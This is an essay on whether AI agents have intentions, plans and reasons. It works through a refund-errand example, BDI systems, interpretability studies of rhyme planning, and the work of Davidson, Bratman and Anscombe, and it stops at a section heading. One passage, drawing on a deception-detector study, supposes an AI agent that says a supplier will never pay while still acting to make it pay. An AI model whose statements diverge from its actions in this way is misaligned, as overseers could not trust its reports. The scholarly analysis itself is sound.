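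Nobody has tested the whole world's population, so Romero and colleagues asked language models to estimate *p* from test-takers' results and a description of the test-takers. To check the method, they gave the models one subgroup's results and asked them to estimate the full sample's. The estimates were off by an average of 3 or 4 percentage points on a set of reasoning puzzles, but by 12 to 16 points on TIMSS, an international school test in mathematics and science. The TIMSS estimates had a correlation of between about 0.5 and 0.7 with the true results, whereas the subgroups' unadjusted scores had a correlation of about 0.83. Romero and colleagues therefore make a more persuasive case for the problem than for their solution, which may be worse than no correction when the material is varied.

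The answers a benchmark counts as correct may not be the ones people give. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave 117 people questions from nine benchmarks, mostly on social and moral judgement. Their answers matched the "correct" ones only 69.7% of the time. One benchmark classes the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but people rated its supportiveness at 69 out of 100 on average. A model that answered as most people do would be marked wrong. Ying and colleagues also distinguish "human-level" systems, which score as well as people, from "human-like" ones, which show similar errors and doubts. A common grammar of action requires neither, since a system could fill the role of agent while being worse than people at most tasks and making different mistakes.

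A fair comparison also depends on the number of attempts. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a photograph that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to answer all four variants correctly on four attempts each.

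This doesn't prove that machines are unreliable where people are reliable. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The comparable figure is 96% to 98%, not 85.8%. Someone with an independent 90.8% chance on each of sixteen answers would get all sixteen right only about one time in five. Real errors cluster, so people would probably do much better than that, but we can't work out how much better from a single-attempt score.

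The choice of questions also favoured people. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries, and Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters had to get it right. The exam is a good way to find weaknesses in models, but it is not a neutral comparison of models and people.

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) borrows two terms from psychological testing. Test-retest reliability is whether the same test gives the same result when repeated, and parallel-forms reliability is whether different versions of a test agree. A researcher can measure the first for the AI agent by restarting the refund errand from the same prompt a hundred times, and the second by changing the supplier's name. The clerk can't start again from the same point because she remembers the first errand. Comparing their consistency would require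 many clerks, or one clerk and many similar errands.

### Four rules for a test of agency

These problems suggest some rules for anyone who proposes a criterion of agency:

1. State the criterion without naming a species.
2. Apply it to ordinary adults, infants, animals and groups as well as to AI systems.
3. Say whether it concerns behaviour, mechanism or origin.
4. Match the conditions of the test.

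The first rule, that a definition shouldn't name a species, is the easiest to follow. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, defines agents as things that perform actions, observe the effects and use the feedback to adapt their actions. This definition follows the rule, though by using the word "actions" it assumes the distinction that a theory of action has to explain. Burke's "human body in conscious or purposive motion" breaks the rule. Changing "human" to "living" would fix that but still exclude software, so the rule doesn't decide in advance that machines can be agents.

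The second rule shows the consequences of a criterion. Suppose an agent must be able to state its reasons in words. Then a baby reaching for a rattle isn't acting, and neither is a dog digging up a bone, but a board of directors may count as an agent because it records its reasons in minutes. Someone can accept these results and keep the criterion, but they can't fairly apply it to software and waive it for the baby.

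The third rule matters because the same words can describe different tests. "It has a purpose" may be a claim about behaviour, that the system keeps pursuing a result when something blocks it. It may be a claim about mechanism, that some internal state represents the result and guides the steps. Or it may be a claim about origin, that nobody else assigned the goal. Each claim needs different evidence. We would learn a lot about behaviour from a thousand repetitions of the refund errand, but nothing about origin, because the manager typed the request every time.

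The fourth rule requires matched conditions, but they need not be identical. Every ape was tested with the same string on the floor, yet the test was unfair to gibbons. In the refund case, the clerk may have years of experience at the firm and a colleague to ask, while the AI agent has a prompt and three tools. It would be fairer to compare the agent with a temporary clerk on her first morning, working from the same documents and written request. Both should also have the same number of attempts.

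### The same standard, but weaker evidence

Sebo's warning against holding AI to stricter standards than people follows from the second rule. Many people resist it because they feel that the AI agent's letters are weaker evidence than the clerk's. That is a good reason to examine the AI agent's letters more closely, but not to hold it to a stricter standard. A shop can require every customer to be eighteen and still check an identity card more carefully if it would be easy to forge. Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch argued in 2023 that language models pose this difficulty for tests of sentience, and called it the gaming problem. A system that learned from human text can reproduce the signs we look for whether or not it has the capacity they usually indicate.

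The point can be put in terms of probability. Let C be the claim that a worker understood the refusal and looked for another route because of it, and let B be the behaviour, a second letter asking for a credit note. How strongly B supports C depends on the ratio

P(B | C) / P(B | not C),

that is, how likely the letter is if the claim is true, divided by how likely it is if the claim is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the top figure is 0.8 for both workers. A clerk who hadn't understood the refusal would hardly ever write such a letter, so her bottom figure might be 0.05 and the ratio 16. A model whose training text included a great many business letters might produce one anyway, because that is how such correspondence often continues. If its bottom figure is 0.4, the ratio is only 2. The claim and the standard are the same for both, but the same letter is eight times stronger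 evidence in her case.

The clerk also learned from other people's letters, so we can't ignore her own training. The difference is that we know from countless other cases how a person who can write such a letter usually deals with refusals. As Millière and Rathkopf note, experiments on people rely on many assumptions of this kind, and we can't take for granted that they hold for language models.

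Similar output in one condition can hide a difference that appears in another. Lappin reports a 2026 experiment in which people and models rated how natural sentences sounded. Without a picture, one model's ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with the human ratings. When a picture came before the sentence, models moved their ratings towards the middle of the scale, while people largely ignored the picture.

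The discount applied to a language model's actions should be large where the training text is full of examples and small where there are few. Suppose the supply contract said that the supplier settles debts only in printer paper, and only if the request arrives on a Thursday. If the AI agent waited until Thursday and asked for 4,800 euros' worth of paper, ordinary business letters would explain much less of its behaviour, and the ratio would rise. A failure on such a test would need to be interpreted as carefully as a success. Lappin points out that models score lower on reasoning about sentences when the test material differs from their training material, and infers that they rely on recognising patterns. He may be right, but someone should first check, as Lampinen did, whether the new test has introduced some other difficulty.

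Evidence from inside the model could also help, because it doesn't depend on how human the letters sound. Suppose engineers found an internal state that registered the refusal, and the agent stopped looking for another route when they suppressed that state. The training text alone would then explain the result poorly. The engineers would need to suppress the state, not just find it, because Millière and Rathkopf warn that a pattern found in a network may contribute little to what the network does. A sceptic who would discount this result and every other result one could describe in advance is holding machines to a stricter standard, which Sebo warned against, rather than asking for better evidence.

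## Do theories of intention and planning carry over to machines?

To decide whether the AI agent in the refund case has a purpose, we need to know what having one requires. Philosophers have a detailed theory of this, based on beliefs, desires and intentions, and computer scientists began turning parts of it into software in the 1980s.

### Reasons that are also causes

The main argument for the standard view, that desires and beliefs cause actions, comes from a 1963 essay by Donald Davidson. His opponents, many of them influenced by Wittgenstein, agreed that a desire and a belief can make an action intelligible but denied that they cause it. Davidson replied that people often have several good reasons for doing something and act on only one of them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Larry goes to a barber who also sells cream soda. He would like a soda, but he goes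 because he wants a haircut. Both desires make the trip reasonable, but for Davidson the desire for a haircut explains it because only that desire, with the matching belief, caused him to go.

Software raises the same question. Suppose the AI agent's standing instructions tell it to consult the contract before it answers any supplier. When it opens the contract after the refusal, either the refusal or the instruction may have prompted it to do so. An engineer can delete the instruction, run the errand a hundred times and count how often the agent still opens the contract, but nobody can run that test on the clerk. If anything in the software counts as a reason at all, it is therefore easier in software than in people to distinguish the reason that caused the action from one that was merely available.

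### The climber's grip

Davidson also raised the best-known problem for his own theory. In his example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his grip would do it. This desire and belief unnerve him so much that his grip loosens. They have caused the movement they would justify, yet he didn't let go on purpose. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. For the act to be intentional, the desire and belief must cause the movement "in the right way", and Davidson doubted that anyone could spell out what that way is.

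In a second example, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. This man did act, since he fired the gun, but few people would say he killed his enemy intentionally.

One proposed repair requires the movement to be sensitive to circumstances. If the rope had been stickier, a climber who was letting go on purpose would have opened his hand further, while the nervous climber's hand would not have adjusted. Harry Frankfurt required the agent to guide the movement as it happens, not just to set it off. For cases like the pigs, others require events to roughly follow the agent's plan. None of these repairs has won general acceptance.

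Deviant chains can occur in software too. Suppose the AI agent writes "ask the supplier for a credit note" in a notes file, and before it sends anything, a faulty backup program mails the file to the supplier, who reads the note and issues the credit. The plan has brought about the intended result, but the agent hasn't carried it out. The sensitivity test correctly excludes this case, because the backup program would have mailed the file whatever it contained. In the original errand, by contrast, the second letter differed from the first because the supplier had refused. The problem and its partial solutions therefore apply to the software much as they apply to the climber.

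### Intentions that settle things

Beliefs and desires may not be enough, even when they cause behaviour in the right way. Someone can want clean teeth, know that this requires a dentist, and do nothing about it for a year. In 1987 Michael Bratman argued that such a person lacks an intention, which is a commitment rather than a desire or a judgement that something would be good.

Suppose you can take one holiday and find Poughkeepsie and Daytona Beach equally attractive. Once you form the intention to go to Daytona Beach, you stop deliberating, even though you still don't think it's the better choice. The intention also raises new questions, such as where to stay, and rules out some answers. A hotel in Poughkeepsie is no longer an option, however cheap it is. An intention has to be fairly stable to play this role, because if you expected to change your mind every morning, you would have no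 reason to book a room.

Bratman argues that beings with limited time and attention need plans because they can't reconsider everything at every moment. A program with a limited context window and computing budget has a similar need. Sergio Tenenbaum, however, argues that intention doesn't have to be a separate state, because the rules for rationally carrying out an action already in progress cover everything that Bratman's future-directed intentions were supposed to explain.

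### Choice with commitment

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque turned Bratman's idea into logic in a 1990 paper, *Intention Is Choice with Commitment*. They started with choice: an agent's goals are whatever holds in all the possible futures it has chosen, from among those it believes possible. They then added commitment. An agent *x* has a "persistent goal" *p* if three things are true:

1. *x* believes that *p* is not true now.
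2. *x* has chosen futures in which *p* becomes true later.
3. *x* will not give up this goal before it believes either that *p* is true or that *p* never will be.

In symbols, with □¬p for "*p* will never be true" and BEFORE(q, r) for "*r* does not come about unless *q* has come about first":

P-GOAL(x, p) = BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ GOAL(x, LATER p) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p), ¬GOAL(x, LATER p)).

To intend an action is to have a persistent goal of both doing it and believing, just beforehand, that one is about to do it. The belief condition prevents some accidents from counting as carrying out the intention. Suppose a climber resolves to drop another man at noon, but at eleven he gets nervous and loses his grip. He has not done what he intended, because he didn't believe he was about to let go.

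Employees don't usually keep at a task until it is finished or hopeless. Cohen and Levesque therefore defined a second kind of persistent goal, which the agent may also drop when it stops believing some further condition *q*. In the refund case, *q* could be "the manager wants the money back". If she writes that the company has decided not to pursue the refund, the clerk can stop without having been any less committed. The same definition applies to the AI agent. The logic can represent a derived goal, but this doesn't settle whether an agent needs goals of its own.

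Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff developed belief-desire-intention systems, or BDI systems, which run on a similar idea. In their control loop, the program starts with a set of beliefs, goals and intentions and then repeats these steps:

1. Read the queue of new events and find the stored plans that fit them. A refusal from a supplier might call up "appeal" and "find another route".
2. Deliberate, which means selecting one or more of these options.
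3. Add the selected options to the store of intentions.
4. Carry out the next step of an intention.
5. Take in new events from outside.
6. Drop goals and intentions that have succeeded.
7. Drop those that have become impossible.

Rao and Georgeff also distinguished degrees of commitment. A "blindly committed" agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded, so it might keep sending the same letter forever. A "single-minded" agent also stops if it believes success is impossible. An "open-minded" agent keeps an intention only while the end is still one of its goals.

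The loop responds to events, but a lasting intention doesn't determine when to act on it. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, calls this the activation problem. An assistant committed to protecting its user's health may still have to judge whether to interrupt a meeting to warn her that she has been sitting for hours. Ferreira, whose account is theoretical and reports no experiments, says that most current AI agents don't make this judgement themselves, and instead act when something external starts them, such as a request or a schedule. That is true of the agent in the refund errand, but the clerk was also waiting for a request from the manager.

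### Where an intention could be in the AI agent

In a BDI program, "belief" and "intention" are names for data structures, so a programmer can identify them, but in a language-model agent several different things could count as a belief or an intention.

| Part | In a BDI program | Candidates in the AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | An entry in a database | The refusal in the prompt, a note in a memory file, or an internal state of the model |
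| Desire | A stored goal | The manager's request, or a tendency produced by training |
| Intention | A plan in the intention store | A written to-do list, or an internal state that favours some later output |
| Dropping an intention | Fixed steps in the loop | The model outputs a final message instead of another tool call |

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, choose the written candidates. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that another team built in 2023. Each character is a language model with a text file of observations. The model scores the observations for importance, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the next day, which it can revise as things happen. One character, whose description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident, asked them what they would like to do there and worked their suggestions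 into the plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini hold that a sentence in such a file can be a belief or a desire because of how the system uses it.

The difficult part is how the system uses a stored plan. A BDI program's code guarantees that a stored intention affects what happens next, but a to-do list in a prompt is more text, and the model may output a tool call that ignores it. The list is a good candidate for an intention only if it settles what the agent will do and filters out conflicting options. We could test this by having the AI agent write down that it will ask for a credit note, then adding an email from a colleague who recommends a debt collector. If the plan filters options, the agent should contact the collector less often than when we delete the plan and change nothing else.

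The plan also has to last for the whole errand. The model retains nothing between calls, so either the commitment is in the text or the model must form it again from the text each time, and it may be lost when the harness shortens the history. If the clerk lost her notebook, she would probably still remember what she had decided.

### Plans inside a single call

The model might also plan without writing anything down. The clearest evidence comes from rhyming poetry, because a poet often has to prepare for a good last word in a line several words earlier.

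In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completed couplets. They trained a second, more readable network to imitate parts of the model, and used it to find "features", patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. In one couplet, the first line ended with "grab it" and the model ended the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model ended the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. When they injected the feature for "rabbit" or "green" while the model completed 25 other poems, the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time.

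These are interventions, so they show more than correlation. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and their methods gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of all the prompts they tried.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for planning. An internal state of the model must cause a particular later word (forward planning), and the same state must also cause earlier words that prepare for that word (backward planning). Being able to predict a later word from the model's internal states isn't enough, because we could also predict the future output of a program that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, and that program doesn't plan.

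In one test, Hanna and Ameisen gave five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "a" or "an" before it reaches "accountant". Only the largest model reliably chose "an" where it was correct. Suppressing the features for the upcoming noun, such as "accountant", made correct answers less likely, and amplifying them fivefold helped models that had failed. In couplets, however, the models showed little backward planning. The researchers could push the larger ones towards a new rhyme, but the words before it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words had.

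Two other studies seem to contradict each other. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, changed the rhymes of 23 open models by altering their internal state near the end of the first line. They concluded that this kind of planning is universal, even in models with one billion parameters. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, replaced the state at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. They tested models with up to 70 billion parameters, but only Gemma-3-27B then followed the new rhyme. It did so 63% of the time at the best layer, though that figure comes from only five pairs of prompts. The larger models in the other families also carried information about the rhyme at the line break, but they relied on the rhyming word itself instead.

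The two results are compatible, given where each team intervened. Maar and colleagues altered the state at the line break or at the last word before it, whichever worked better. Altering the last word's state is close to giving the model a different first line, and a model that only looks back at that line when producing the rhyme would respond to this too. In a second test, they removed the first line and the final word and had the model complete what was left. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance. This is some evidence of preparation, though topic may explain part of it, since a line about the night naturally leads to one that ends in "light".

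*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) describes a simpler task in which two models generated random samples. Their internal states showed signs of later output. These signs were much weaker for output further ahead, but grew stronger as the model's own output accumulated in the prompt. Some of what looks like keeping to a plan may therefore come from the text the model has already written.

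By Bratman's standard, the "rabbit" state is only partly an intention. It guided the choice of means, since the model chose "like" to lead up to "rabbit", but it didn't settle which word would end the line, because "habit" was active at the same time. It also lasted only one line of verse. All the models in these studies are small or old compared with those that run agents in late 2026, so their limits may not apply to newer models.

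Engineers could try the same method on the refund errand. After reading the contract, the AI agent might look up the supplier's next invoice, which makes sense only if the agent is going to ask for a credit against that invoice. If suppressing the internal state for "credit note" stopped the agent from looking up the invoice, that would show backward planning across two tool calls.

### The case for real beliefs and desires

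If the AI agent has states that work like this, some philosophers would say that nothing more is needed. For dispositionalists such as Robert Stalnaker, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. Interpretationists, including Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if they make good sense of its behaviour. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents qualify on both views. The Smallville character's many conversations, for example, would be hard to explain without the goal of a party.

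Dennett's "intentional stance" is the strategy of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as rational. We predict a chess program's next move by saying that it wants to protect its queen, because working through its code would take far too long. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, describe the stance as a practical tool that implies nothing about what the program really is. Dennett made a stronger claim, quoted by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, that a system whose behaviour the stance predicts well "is in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

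This doesn't mean that every thermometer has beliefs, because the stance has to explain more than a description of the device would. The bank's rule for reversing duplicate transfers fails that test, since anyone who has read the rule already knows everything it will do. The AI agent probably passes, because nobody could work out its second letter from its billions of parameters, but we can predict the letter quite well by assuming that the agent wants the money back and has found a clause that helps.

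One successful prediction may not reveal a stable disposition, though. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) uses robust dispositions to act as one of its two main tests. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) likewise ties agency to pursuing coherent goals across many environments, and notes that language models can act differently because of irrelevant features of a prompt. If the AI agent looked for another route only when the manager's request ended with a full stop, it would be odd to say it wanted the money.

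It can also be unclear whose beliefs and desires the stance picks out. According to *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), a model's prompt narrows down the beliefs, desires and intentions of a hypothetical author, and the model continues the text as that author would. On this account, the desire to recover 4,800 euros might belong to a character in the text rather than to the system producing it.

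Conversation gives little help in telling the two apart. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a purely conversational model has no sharp line between acting and talking, so when it contradicts itself, no behaviour shows which statement it believes. When a model can use tools, we can also look at what it does. For example, the AI agent might write that the supplier will never pay but keep looking for ways to make it pay.

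On some theories, having beliefs and desires takes more than behaving in the right ways. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that believing something partly consists in being disposed to have certain conscious experiences, so a system that behaved like a believer but felt nothing would be a borderline case. On the hedonic theory of desire, wanting the money back involves being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have arrived, so if the AI agent can't feel pleasure, it can't want anything. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that most theories of belief and desire don't require such feelings, and that a person could act from duty without any pleasure.

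### The case that the meaning is ours

According to Facal, Hattiangadi denies that language models are agents because they have no beliefs, desires or intentions and only reproduce statistical patterns in language. She and Anders Schoubye give a fuller argument in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), which starts from ambiguity. If Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, she may mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and what she intends to communicate determines which. The intention needn't be conscious. It can consist in her concept of the animal explaining why she spoke.

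According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, a model has no such concepts. It splits text into numbered fragments that contain no information about meaning, and the fragments for "bat" are the same whichever sense is meant. Its training rewards it for predicting fragments, so if it intends anything, it intends to predict the next one. When we read its output, we pretend that a competent speaker wrote it and give it "ersatz" meaning, as we might if an ant's trail in the sand happened to spell a sentence.

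On this view, the AI agent's letter to the supplier wasn't a request, even though the supplier treated it as one and returned the money. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can accept everything an auditor would find in the correspondence.

Their argument belongs to an older dispute over derived and intrinsic meaning. Ink on a page has derived meaning, because people use it to express their thoughts. Philosophers such as John Searle hold that thoughts have intrinsic meaning, which doesn't depend on anyone interpreting them. Dennett replied that even our own thoughts have derived meaning, which comes from the natural selection that shaped our brains.

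The objection that machines have only derived meaning is strongest against written plans. A note that reads "ask for a credit note" has meaning because people use English. The same is true of the clerk's to-do list, but she also has thoughts about it. The objection is harder to make against a model's internal states, because nobody assigned meanings to them and researchers had to discover what they correspond to.

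Some of their findings count against Hattiangadi and Schoubye's description of a model as having no stored information about places, only about which fragments tend to occur together. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found that features for Texas were active between the question and the answer, "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The word "bat" also has the same code in both senses only at the input stage. In later layers, the internal state at that word depends on the words before it.

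Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that "Texas" is the researchers' label, and that the same activity would fit countless other interpretations. To support this, they imagine a community whose language, English*, has the same sentences as English in the same patterns but with entirely different meanings. A model trained on its texts would have the same parameters as one trained on English, so the parameters can't contain the meanings.

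That seems right, but it may prove less than they need. Many philosophers hold that the meaning of a person's words also depends on things outside her head. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers has a different chemical composition. Someone there could be the exact double of a person here and still mean something different by "water". We still think both of them mean something by the word.

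Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a language model's words can refer to things because the model gets them from people who use them that way. Suppose Lucy has read only one thing about the mathematician Peano, and it is false. She can still refer to him because she got his name from people who use it for him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply, following Saul Kripke, that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark isn't referring to the emperor when they call the pet. On this view, whether a model's words refer depends on whether it can have intentions, which is the question the argument about meaning was supposed to help answer.

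An AI agent also differs from a model that only continues text, because its letters have effects and developers can train it on whether they work. Suppose that in English* "please issue a credit note" meant "please close our account". The supplier would close the account, the next invoice would still be for the full amount, and the agent would learn from training on results to write something else. A sceptic could reinterpret the ledger and the invoices too, so that every pattern stayed the same. But one could do the same with the signals that reach the clerk's brain, and nobody takes that to show that she doesn't know what a refund is.

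## Can a machine know and say why it is acting?

On most theories of belief and desire, something inside the agent makes its behaviour an action. Anscombe began with the behaviour instead, complaining that philosophers who want to know a man's intentions treat what he actually does as the last thing to examine. If her approach works, we may be able to describe what the clerk and the AI agent did in the same terms without settling what goes on inside either of them.

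### The question "Why?"

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, gives examples of other senses. Someone who hears that the cafeteria is serving French fries may ask "Why?" to get evidence, such as a sign that said so. Someone who hears that the lights went out may ask it to learn the cause, such as a blown fuse. But someone who asks why a man suddenly walked out of a lecture wants to know his reason, perhaps that he needed more coffee.

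Anscombe explained the sense of the question "Why?" she had in mind by describing how people reject it. She couldn't define it as the sense that asks for a reason for acting, because that was the notion she was trying to explain. One way to reject the question is to say "I was not aware I was doing that". A man sawing a plank may not know that it belongs to Smith, in which case he isn't sawing Smith's plank intentionally. People can also reject the question because a movement was involuntary, like the spasm that sometimes comes with falling asleep.

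In Anscombe's best-known example, a man moves his arm up and down to pump water into the tank of a house. He knows that someone has poisoned the water, and the people in the house are leaders of a murderous regime. If we ask why he is moving his arm, the answer is that he is operating the pump. He is operating the pump because he is replenishing the water supply, and he is replenishing the supply because he is poisoning the inhabitants. Each answer gives a wider description of the same action and states his intention in doing what the previous description names. Anscombe called this series the A–D order.

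Other descriptions are also true of him. The pump clicks in a rhythm, and muscles in his arm contract. God and the Good Life's *Anscombe’s Intention*, a teaching essay, puts the question to him about these too, and he replies that he didn't realise he was doing them. They therefore fall outside the series. We can draw up the same kind of series for the refund case:

| | The man at the pump | The AI agent |
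|---|---|---|
| A | Moving his arm | Outputting a tool call |
| B | Operating the pump | Opening the contract |
| C | Replenishing the water supply | Looking for another route |
| D | Poisoning the inhabitants | Getting the 4,800 euros back |
| True, but outside the series | Clicking out a rhythm | Warming a data centre |

Thompson (1998) points out in *Intention*, an encyclopedia entry on Anscombe's book, that reasoning follows such a series in reverse. The clerk starts from the money and works down to the contract.

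Anscombe wanted these steps to describe "not what (psychologically) goes on, but an order". She didn't think that people run through them in their heads, and she denied that calling an action intentional mentions any extra feature it has at the time. She also applied the order to animals. We ask why a cat is crouching and answer that it is stalking a bird, although the cat can't tell us this.

### Breaking eggs and making an omelette

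Michael Thompson, who wrote that encyclopedia entry, later built a theory of action on answers of this kind. "I am breaking eggs because I am making an omelette" explains one action by a larger action that contains it. Thompson calls this a naive explanation. A sophisticated explanation mentions a mental state instead, as in "because I want an omelette". Most philosophers would treat the naive version as shorthand for the sophisticated one. According to Hurley's (2009) review of Thompson's 2008 book *Life and Action*, Thompson thinks actions explain actions at the most basic level, and that "I want to" and "I intend to" describe actions that are still at an early stage.

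A statement in the progressive, such as "I am making an omelette", can be true even if the phone rings and the omelette never gets made. Describing goals this way solves a problem with defining a goal as the change that a sequence of steps brings about. Under that definition, failed attempts had no goal or the wrong one. If the supplier had refused the credit note too, the clerk would still have been opening the contract because she was getting the money back, even though she never got it.

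This is the most promising proposal so far for a common grammar. It provides a rule for joining steps, which the lists of roles lacked, and we can apply the rule without mentioning a body, a feeling or a belief. The sentence "It is opening the contract because it is looking for another route" has the same form whether "it" is a program, a committee or an animal.

One part of the theory does seem to assume a body. Speaks (2009), in *Naive and sophisticated action theories*, states Thompson's condition like this:

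A is φ-ing intentionally → ∃ψ (A is ψ-ing because A is φ-ing).

The condition is that whenever someone does something intentionally, she does something else because she is doing it. Making the omelette meets this condition because she breaks eggs to make it. But breaking eggs is also intentional, so it needs a part of its own, and so on without end. Thompson accepts that every intentional action contains infinitely many others, and denies that the agent must have thought of them all beforehand. This infinite division is acceptable for the movement of a hand, which has to move halfway before it moves all the way. But a language model outputs text in fragments, and outputting one fragment has no smaller action as a part, unless we count the arithmetic inside the model. We could fix this by requiring only that an intentional action either have another action as a part or be part of one itself.

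A more serious objection concerns mistakes. Suppose a woman fetches a knife and says she is making a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, but there is no jelly in the house. Her explanation is false because she isn't making that sandwich, yet she did fetch the knife for a reason, which must have been that she wanted the sandwich. Everything would have seemed the same to her if there had been jelly, so wanting must be the real reason in successful cases too.

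Thompson replies that the same argument would prove that nobody ever has a reason to fetch a knife, only a reason to try to fetch one, which he finds absurd. Speaks notes that this reply suggests the argument is wrong but doesn't identify the mistake. The dispute matters a great deal for the AI agent. Suppose the supplier had gone out of business before the errand began. Then the agent wasn't getting the money back, but it was presumably trying to. Its letters were part of the trying if trying is an early stage of doing, but if trying is a mental state, we again have to argue about whether software has desires.

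Hurley also worries that explaining an action by a larger one only postpones the question of why anyone does the larger one. Anscombe thought the questions could stop when someone says what is desirable about the thing she wants. The clerk could say that the money belongs to the company. The AI agent could output the same sentence, but the sentence alone would not show that this was its reason.

Naive explanations, like Burke's five terms, fit even a thermostat, which is closing its switch because it is heating the room. Anscombe could exclude the thermostat because her "Why?" doesn't apply to anything that is unaware of what it is doing. But then her account requires the agent to have this awareness, as well as requiring an order in what it does.

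### Actions done for no reason

Some intentional actions have no further purpose. A man idly drumming his fingers on a table may answer "Why?" with "No reason". Anscombe thought the question still applies to his action, just as the question of how much money someone has in his pocket still applies when the answer is "None".

O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, argues that the comparison fails. "None" gives an amount of money, zero, but "No reason" doesn't give a reason. Someone who says it is correcting the questioner, like someone who answers "Why did you steal the tarts?" with "I didn't steal the tarts!" So there are intentional actions to which the question "Why?" doesn't properly apply.

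One repair O'Brien considers is to say that the question applies whenever it draws out the agent's knowledge of what he is doing. This covers the finger-drummer, who knows that he is drumming for no reason. But then the agent's knowledge is enough to identify the action as intentional, and the question adds nothing. Another repair is to restrict the claim to typical intentional actions. O'Brien replies that acting for reasons is typical of adults with well-developed rational capacities, so the restricted claim describes those adults rather than action itself.

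Her argument seems right to me as far as the definition goes, but it does less damage to the A–D order.

A grammar can describe how steps combine without requiring every action to be a step towards something else, just as English allows one-word sentences. But with a common grammar, we can't expect to identify actions just by asking "Why?" That test would work poorly for AI agents anyway, because a language model will usually give a reason for anything when asked.

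### Knowing without looking

Anscombe illustrated practical knowledge with a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the detective has written something down wrong, but if the shopper's list doesn't match, the mistake is in what he bought. Practical knowledge resembles the shopper's list because it sets the standard for the action. Anscombe described such knowledge with a phrase from Thomas Aquinas, "the cause of what it understands".

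Zhang and Varshney, in *Conceptualizing Agency*, adopt three conditions for intentional action from the philosopher John Schwenkler. Someone does something intentionally only if she knows that she is doing it, knows this without observing herself, and can explain why she is doing it without observing herself. Newstead (2009), in *Interpreting Anscombe’s Intention §32ff*, gives the example of a teacher who has planned what to write on the board and knows what she will write before there is anything to see.

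These conditions may be too strict even for people. Davidson imagined a man pressing hard on a page to make ten carbon copies, without knowing whether the tenth is legible. If it is, he has made ten copies intentionally without knowing it. Davidson required only that people know what they are doing under some description, such as "making carbon copies". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a reply on Anscombe's behalf. If the man can check the copies and make more, he does know that he is making ten. If he has only one attempt, success depends too much on luck to be intentional.

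For the AI agent, the difficulty is that its answer must not rest on observation. If the manager asks the agent afterwards why it opened the contract, the harness puts the whole history into the prompt, and the model can infer an answer from it, as the detective would. But when the model processes its earlier output again, it normally recreates the internal states that accompanied that output, and its answer could draw on those as well as the text.

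An agent's written plan could work like a shopper's list. Suppose the agent's notes say to request a credit note, but its draft letter requests a cheque. If it corrects the letter to match the notes, it is using them as a shopper uses his list. If it instead changes the notes to match the letter, it is only keeping a record.

Zhang and Varshney think no such result would be enough, because they see giving reasons as something conscious beings do with one another, which an AI system can only simulate. They accept that a sailor can haul a rope intentionally without knowing the ship's whole plan, because he defers to a captain who knows it, but they deny that software can defer in this way. Their argument depends on the premise that giving reasons requires consciousness, which they do little to defend. Anyone who requires a spoken reason for intentional action would also have to deny that Anscombe's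 cat is stalking the bird intentionally.

### Do a model's stated reasons match what moved it?

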